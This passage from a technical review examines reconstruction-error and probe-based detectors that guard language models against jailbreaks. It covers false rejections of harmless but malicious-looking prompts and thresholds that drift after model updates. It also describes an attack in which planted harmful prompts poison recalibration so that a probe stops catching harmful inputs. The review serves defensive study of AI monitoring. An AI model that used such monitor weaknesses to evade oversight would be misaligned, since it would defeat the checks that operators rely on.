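The error grew with the distance from real text, which is what a drift detector needs. But these are averages, and Lamb and colleagues set no threshold. If individual errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30% of the average, a 95th-percentile threshold would be at 149% of the average, and even after 300 characters it would flag only about 30% of texts.

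The experiment is mainly of historical interest. Three hundred characters is about fifty words, and current models write coherently for far longer, so their hidden states may drift more slowly or in other ways. Detectors that use the prompt-end feature would miss any such drift because they score the input once, before the answer begins.

### Why unusual is not the same as harmful

People sometimes use reconstruction error to detect attacks, on the assumption that attacks look different from ordinary use. This works only to the extent that the unusual inputs are also the harmful ones. Reconstruction error reflects how unusual an input is relative to the autoencoder's training data, but harm depends on what someone could do with the language model's answer.

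An input can be familiar or unusual, and either kind can be harmless or harmful. An ordinary math problem is familiar and harmless, a Shakespeare sonnet sent to a math tutor is unusual and harmless, and a harmful request hidden in a strange format is unusual and harmful. But a request for help with a fraudulent letter can be short, fluent and polite, like legitimate requests for help with letters. An autoencoder trained on those legitimate requests would probably reconstruct the fraudulent one accurately. A stricter threshold would reject more harmless inputs like the sonnet and might still miss the fraudulent request.

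To detect harm, a designer therefore has to give the autoencoder a vector in which harmful inputs are unusual. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* with their Safety Pattern Auto-Encoder, a detector for models that take both images and text.

### Reconstructing a safety profile

The Safety Pattern Auto-Encoder reconstructs a list of per-layer probabilities that an input is unsafe, rather than hidden states. Liang and colleagues train a linear classifier on each layer of the vision-language model to estimate this probability, and keep the layers whose classifiers are more than about 90% accurate. They then train the autoencoder on the lists from 320 safe inputs. An attack that gets past the model's refusal tends to leave raised probabilities in some layers, and the autoencoder reconstructs such a list badly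 because it was trained only on lists from safe inputs.

The autoencoder learns from safe inputs alone, but the layer classifiers also need unsafe ones. Liang and colleagues trained the classifiers on 100 pairs of safe and openly unsafe requests. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), another version of the paper, describes the method as requiring no attack data. That is accurate because none of the unsafe requests were jailbreak attacks, but the system still needs labelled examples of harmful requests.

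Liang and colleagues tested the detector on three vision-language models with five kinds of attack that were not in its training data. When the safe test inputs came from SEED-Bench, a set of questions about images, the AUROC was at least 0.9997 in every case. With safe inputs from MM-Vet2, a harder set, the AUROC averaged between 0.968 and 0.982, and the lowest single result was 0.891.

Replacing the lists of probabilities with the raw hidden states of all layers lowered the average AUROC to between 0.151 and 0.483, depending on the model, which is worse than chance. On all three models, the autoencoder tended to reconstruct attacks better than safe inputs.

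Image type may explain this reversal. The training images were synthetic, and the test attacks came largely from a dataset that also contains synthetic images. If the SEED-Bench images were mostly photographs, the attacks would have resembled the training data more closely than the safe inputs did. The raw vectors were also very long for an autoencoder trained on 320 examples. A better-trained autoencoder might do better, but this result is a clear reason not to treat the reconstruction error of raw hidden states as a measure of danger.

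It is less clear how much the autoencoder itself adds. Liang and colleagues compared it with a rule that flags an input if any layer's probability exceeds the highest value in the validation data. The rule's AUROC ranged from 0.710 to 0.879. They didn't include the average probability over all layers in that comparison, though it is much simpler than an autoencoder. It might also have worked well, because attacked inputs had visibly higher probabilities than safe ones in most layers.

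The five attacks were fixed in advance, and an adversary who knows how a detector works may be able to lower its score.

### One threshold, two sets of safe inputs

For practical use, Liang and colleagues set each threshold at the 90th percentile of the errors on about 200 safe inputs from a third dataset, MOAT. Each threshold should then falsely reject about 10% of similar safe inputs. The table compares the thresholds with the errors on the test data.

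| Model | Threshold | Lowest error of any attack | Mean error, SEED-Bench (safe) | Mean error, MM-Vet2 (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.010 | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.071 | 0.109 | 0.008 | 0.106 |
| CogVLM | 0.041 | 0.059 | 0.002 | 0.080 |

The detector caught every attack because all of them had errors above the threshold. On SEED-Bench, Liang and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms, of 0.985 to 0.995. With no missed attacks and equal numbers of safe and attacked inputs, these scores correspond to falsely rejecting 1% to 3% of the safe inputs.

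MM-Vet2 is a different matter, because its *average* safe input has an error above the threshold. Liang and colleagues give no false-rejection rate for it, but their statistics allow an estimate. If $\mu$ is the mean error, $M$ the largest error and $\delta$ the threshold, the share of inputs above the threshold must be at least

$$\frac{\mu - \delta}{M - \delta}$$

This minimum is between 5% and 8% for the three models, but the true rates are probably much higher. If the errors follow a gamma distribution with the reported means and standard deviations (a common shape for skewed positive quantities), the thresholds reject 43% to 52% of the safe inputs. For LLaVA, we can check one part of this estimate. One attack type produced errors very close to 0.48, and its AUROC implies that about 2.9% of the MM-Vet2 inputs had errors above 0.48, compared with the 2.7% that the gamma distribution predicts.

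The same threshold rejects 1% to 3% of one set of safe inputs and probably close to half of another, neither near the intended 10%. The AUROC of about 0.98 does not show this. Including some MM-Vet2 questions in the validation data would raise the threshold and reduce false rejections, but the lowest attack error for LLaVA is barely above the current threshold, so some attacks would then pass.

### Harmless prompts that look malicious

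MM-Vet2 questions are hard but don't look harmful. Other harmless prompts share words and topics with harmful ones. For example, a shop owner may ask which shoplifting methods to watch for, or a parent may ask how to bake a bomb-shaped cake. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call these prompts pseudo-malicious and test how often detectors flag them in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

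They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a sample of 200 ordinary harmless prompts, then tested the detector on harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection built to provoke needless refusals. The table shows six of the eight detectors.

| Detector | Basis of the decision | Jailbreaks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Malicious-looking prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | Judgment of another language model | 99% | 4% | 55% |
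| HSF | Classifier on the last layer's hidden states | 38% | 5% | 32% |
| GradCuff | How the model's tendency to refuse changes | 90% | 5% | 12% |
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a "refusal" direction | 83% | 5% | 6% |
| SaP | Learned safe region in one layer | 73% | 4% | 3% |
| Manifold trajectories | Nearest neighbours in every layer | 95% | 5% | 2% |

All six flag about the same share of ordinary prompts, as intended, but the share of malicious-looking prompts they flag ranges from 2% to 55%. SelfDefend would look excellent in a test without the malicious-looking prompts.

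At each layer, Zhang and colleagues' detector ranks 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious, by their distance from the last token's hidden state, then records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless prompts. A harmless input should stay close to other harmless prompts across layers, while a jailbreak tends to start near malicious prompts and move towards harmless ones in later layers. An isolation forest, trained only on the rank lists of harmless prompts, flags inputs with unusual lists. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the forest with principal component analysis, a linear counterpart of an autoencoder, the average AUROC on three attacks dropped from 0.938 to 0.814.

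The 2% needs a qualification because a quarter of the harmless reference prompts came from OR-Bench, the same collection as the test prompts, so the detector had examples of this kind. Zhang and colleagues also gave such prompts to the other detectors as extra training data. SelfDefend's false alarms dropped from 55% to 26% with no loss of detection, but the share of jailbreaks SaP caught fell from 73% to 41%. Extra data alone evidently doesn't explain the detector's good result, though test prompts from another source would have been a harder test.

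None of the detectors in the table uses an autoencoder, but *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does, for inputs that combine images and text. It uses GPT-4o to turn safety policies into a list of unsafe concepts, then measures how closely each input matches every concept. An autoencoder trained on safe inputs reconstructs these similarity scores, and the detector treats a large error as a sign of harm. The list of concepts can change as new inputs arrive.

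In Zhang and colleagues' tests, JailDAM falsely flagged 27.1% of malicious-looking but harmless inputs when it protected LLaVA, and 21.4% when it protected Qwen-VL. JailDAM doesn't use the protected model's hidden states, so the gap probably reflects variation between test runs. Both rates are high, and JailDAM's design explains why. Unlike most ordinary safe inputs, a question about preventing shoplifting closely matches a concept such as theft, so its pattern of similarities is unusual. The autoencoder can learn to accept such patterns only if its safe training data contain enough of them.

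## Evidence from live use: rare events, changing traffic and the cost of each error

No published study appears to report false-acceptance and false-rejection rates for an autoencoder that checks a language model's hidden states in live use. The closest evidence comes from chatbots, detectors of harmful requests, and experiments that simulate a change in traffic.

### What operators have published

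*Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes the out-of-scope detector in IBM's platform for business chatbots. Before showing it to users, the researchers ran it for months on a random 10% of live traffic and compared its results with the previous version's. For more than 85% of queries, the chatbot's top confidence score changed by less than 10%. The new detector would therefore seldom have disrupted customers' existing settings, but the comparison doesn't measure how often either version was wrong.

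IBM's detector measures the distance to the nearest training example. Qian and colleagues also tried an autoencoder, but only offline. With thresholds set to accept 95% of in-scope queries, the autoencoder accepted 25.6% of out-of-scope queries on average over their benchmark datasets, compared with 27.2% for the distance method.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tests probes trained on labelled harmful and harmless prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that now run in Gemini, but the published error rates come from test sets, not live monitoring.

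Out-of-scope inputs can be common in live use. *HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) collected the first messages that users sent to three live chatbots over 15 days. Annotators judged 42% of the messages to a mattress retailer to be out of scope, 54% of those to a seller of fitness supplements, and 72% of those to an online gaming company. These shares are somewhat inflated because any message that mixed languages or used a non-Latin script counted as out of scope, whatever its topic.

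### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

A flag's reliability depends largely on the share of inputs that are OOD. Suppose a detector catches 90% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 inputs.

| | 1% are OOD | 20% are OOD |
|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 1,800 |
| False rejections | 495 | 400 |
| All flags | 585 | 2,200 |
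| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 82% |
| False acceptances | 10 | 200 |

In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD, the detector catches a share $c$ of them, and the false-rejection rate is $r$, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) r}$$

With the rates above, half the flags are correct when about 5% of inputs are OOD. With the OOD shares in the three chatbots, between 93% and 98% of flags would be correct.

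The number of flags is a poor guide to whether any OOD inputs are present. When 1% of inputs are OOD, the detector flags 5.85% of traffic, compared with 5% when none are. If the threshold was set on only 100 validation prompts, the actual false positive rate can easily differ from the 5% target by more than this 0.85-point gap.

Setting the threshold at a higher percentile makes each flag more reliable but catches fewer failures. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports figures for a monitor that combines Mahalanobis distance with a guard model, a classifier for unsafe content. The last two columns apply these figures to 10,000 cases, 1% of which are failures.

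| False-positive rate | Failures caught | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 56.3% | 198 | 22% |
| 1% | 43.1% | 99 | 30% |
| 0.5% | 34.9% | about 50 | 41% |

Even at the strictest setting, most flags are wrong, and the monitor misses 65 of the 100 failures instead of 44.

### How a threshold ages

A percentile threshold keeps its false-rejection rate only while incoming familiar inputs remain exchangeable with the validation inputs. That can change when users bring new topics or write in other languages. It can also change when the operator edits the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each user's message, because the edit can alter the hidden states of every token that follows.

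Prompt length alone can make a threshold unusable. Kramár and colleagues tested a probe that flagged 1.12% of short harmless prompts but 82.14% of very long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For each of its 20 internal scores, the probe took the maximum over all tokens, so a longer prompt gave it more chances to find a high value. Their preferred probe averages over short windows before taking the maximum, and its false-positive rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.23%. A detector that uses the prompt-end feature doesn't take a maximum over tokens, but its errors could still change with length for other reasons.

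*Edge Triggering in IoT Mesh Networks* (2026) describes the same problem for an autoencoder in a simulated sensor network. The autoencoder learns background noise at one power level, and its 99th-percentile threshold never changes. The noise then drifts by up to 6 decibels, a fourfold change in power. For a linear autoencoder without bias terms, quadrupling the power quadruples the squared error, so ordinary noise could easily exceed the threshold.

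### A new base model under an old threshold

The best measurements of how a fixed threshold performs after a model update come from *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026). Shire and Kim trained a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of the harmless ones. They then replaced the language model with a related version and left the probe and threshold unchanged.

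In the worst case, switching from Mistral-7B v0.1 to its instruction-tuned version raised the share of harmless prompts flagged from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.006. With a threshold set to flag 5%, the rate rose about fivefold. Across 18 comparisons at the 1% setting, the rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. In that last comparison, the share of harmful prompts the probe detected dropped from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC.

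A uniform shift in scores can produce this pattern. If harmless prompts' scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If the scores of all prompts, harmless and harmful, then rise by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold lies only 1.03 above the new harmless mean, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. The ranking of prompts doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same.

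Three of the comparisons also changed the system prompt or the chat template (the markers that separate the user's words from the model's). In these, the rate changed by factors of 1.0, 2.3 and 5.9, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the new format from that of the new weights.

These results concern probes, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with an autoencoder on prompts. A probe measures position along one direction, so an update can move its score either way. Reconstruction error sums squared deviations in every direction the autoencoder can't copy, so a new model will probably raise it more often than lower it. *Gemma Scope* (2024) offers some support, because it found that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model's hidden states worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version when judged by the model's next-token predictions, but their reconstruction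 error looked worse. A higher error after an update may therefore reflect changes that hardly affect the model's answers.

### Recalibration and its hazard

After the model changes, the designer can run the stored validation prompts through the new version and compute a new threshold. In nine tests, this brought Shire and Kim's false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It didn't always restore detection, though. After the Mistral update, the recalibrated probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40%. With an autoencoder, the designer could also retrain the network on the new hidden states, which takes little computation for a few thousand prompts.

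Stored prompts don't help recalibrate the detector after traffic changes, because they represent the old traffic. Recent inputs are more representative but include an unknown number of OOD inputs. If the designer recalibrates on all of them, the detector flags about 5% of traffic regardless of how much of it is OOD. If 2,000 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the detector flags about 500 inputs and so catches at most about a quarter of the OOD ones.

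Recalibrating only on accepted inputs has the opposite problem. Each update cuts off the top 5% of what the previous threshold let through. After ten updates, the detector accepts only $0.95^{11}$, or 57%, of familiar inputs, even if the traffic never changes.

An attacker can exploit recalibration with very few inputs. Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 reference prompts with the harmful prompts that scored highest. A 1% threshold lies near the tenth-highest score, so these ten prompts pushed it above the score of every harmless prompt, and the probe then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. With 1,000 validation inputs, 50 reconstruction errors lie above a 95th-percentile threshold, so a similar attack would need about 50 prompts.

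One defence is a second threshold that excludes inputs with large errors from the update. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) uses one for machinery, with separate running statistics for each operating condition. The alarm threshold still follows gradual drift. But the second threshold depends only on the size of an error, not its cause. If a company launches a product and all the questions about it have large errors, the update will never include them, but it will include OOD inputs with moderate errors.

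Human labels solve part of this problem. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) proposes labelling every flagged input and a small random sample of accepted ones. In the example with 20% OOD inputs, the detector accepts 7,800 inputs, of which 200 are OOD. A 2% sample contains 156 inputs, about four of them OOD, and dividing four by 0.02 gives an estimate of 200. Labelling is least informative when OOD inputs are rare. If only 1% of inputs are OOD, the detector accepts ten of them, and a 2% sample will usually contain none.

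Retraining may not help even when the labels are correct. *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (2026) studied reconstruction-based detectors for time series that kept learning during use. They did not reliably get better at detecting anomalies, even when they learned only from data labeled normal.

Designers also have to decide when to recalibrate. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. With windows of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 inputs after an artificial shift. But the monitor's own threshold can also go out of date. Under the mixed traffic typical of production, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong first recalibrated the monitor on representative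 traffic.

### Who receives the false rejections

Like familiar math problems that contain tables, prompts from a small group of users can be rejected far more often than the overall 5%. Suppose 500 of 10,000 familiar prompts come from customers who mix two languages. The detector rejects 200 of these and 300 of the other 9,500. The overall rejection rate is 5%, but the rate is 40% for the small group and 3.2% for everyone else. Shaheen and Mendelson raise this risk for their own detector.

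Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security, so people who defend systems would trigger it about ten times as often. After the Mistral update, one of Shire and Kim's probes flagged 48% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 5%.

Setting a separate threshold for such a group takes a lot of data. If 5% of prompts come from the group, a random validation set of 100 contains about five of them. A corrected 95% threshold needs at least 19 prompts from the group, which takes about 380 random prompts. Getting 1,000 takes about 20,000 random prompts or targeted collection. The system must also recognise when an incoming prompt is from the group. Since the group's threshold will be higher, more OOD inputs from its members will pass.

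### Setting the percentile by cost

Let $C_r$ be the cost of a false rejection and $C_a$ the cost of a false acceptance. With $F$ and $G$ again standing for the shares of familiar and OOD inputs with errors at or below the threshold, the expected cost per input is

$$(1-\pi)\,C_r\,[1-F(\delta)] + \pi\,C_a\,G(\delta)$$

Suppose a detector catches 70% of OOD inputs with its threshold at the 99th percentile, 90% at the 95th and 95% at the 90th. On 10,000 inputs, it would make the following errors.

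| Percentile | False rejections, 1% OOD | False acceptances, 1% OOD | False rejections, 20% OOD | False acceptances, 20% OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99th | 99 | 30 | 80 | 600 |
| 95th | 495 | 10 | 400 | 200 |
| 90th | 990 | 5 | 800 | 100 |

With 1% OOD inputs, moving from the 99th to the 95th percentile prevents 20 false acceptances but causes 396 more false rejections. This is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is at least 20 times as harmful as a false rejection. Moving from the 95th to the 90th percentile is worthwhile only if it is more than 99 times as harmful. With 20% OOD inputs, the two break-even ratios are 0.8 and 4.

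False rejections do little harm when the base model is capable, but the amount of harm depends on the add-on. In MoLEM, wrongly rejecting a math problem loses about 0.29 correct answers on average. Wrongly accepting a code prompt may lose about 0.18, judging by how much code accuracy fell after math training when all subjects shared one group of modules. The second loss is about 0.6 times the first, so a detector like the one in the table should use the 99th percentile even when 20% of inputs are OOD. For science, where the modules hardly help, a much lower percentile would be reasonable.

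In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) used a clustering method's reconstruction error to decide which of 6,492 real messages from a deployed dialogue system to pass from a small classifier to a language model. The effect of passing on more messages depended on the quality of the language model. With an off-the-shelf model, lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.05 reduced the F1 score from 0.831 to 0.790. With a fine-tuned model, the score hardly changed (0.852 and 0.853), so the extra messages mainly added computing time.

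Refusing a customer, or handing the conversation to a person, has more serious consequences. Kramár and colleagues weighed the errors explicitly by choosing the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates, with weights of 50 for false flags on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false flags on harmless security questions. These weights apply to rates, so they don't mean that one false flag is worse than one missed attack. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the ten-to-one weighting treats one missed attack as about as bad as 100 false flags on ordinary prompts. When the probe passed the 8% of prompts it was least sure about to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a second check, the combination had a lower test error than either one alone, although the uncertainty was wide.

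In a safety-critical system, a missed fault can cost thousands of times as much as a false alarm, which would justify a threshold below the 90th percentile. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), which covers a space launcher, reports a false-positive rate of 3% on one test set and 6% on another, though the 3% represents only two cases, so chance could explain the difference. Raising the alarm thresholds to reduce false positives led to more missed faults. But a false alarm that aborts a launch is also expensive, so the right percentile depends on whether an alarm stops the engine or prompts an engineer to investigate.

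Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, recommend planning before deployment how to respond to an alert, assess its impact and correct its cause. They base this advice on a literature review, not on measurements from systems in use.
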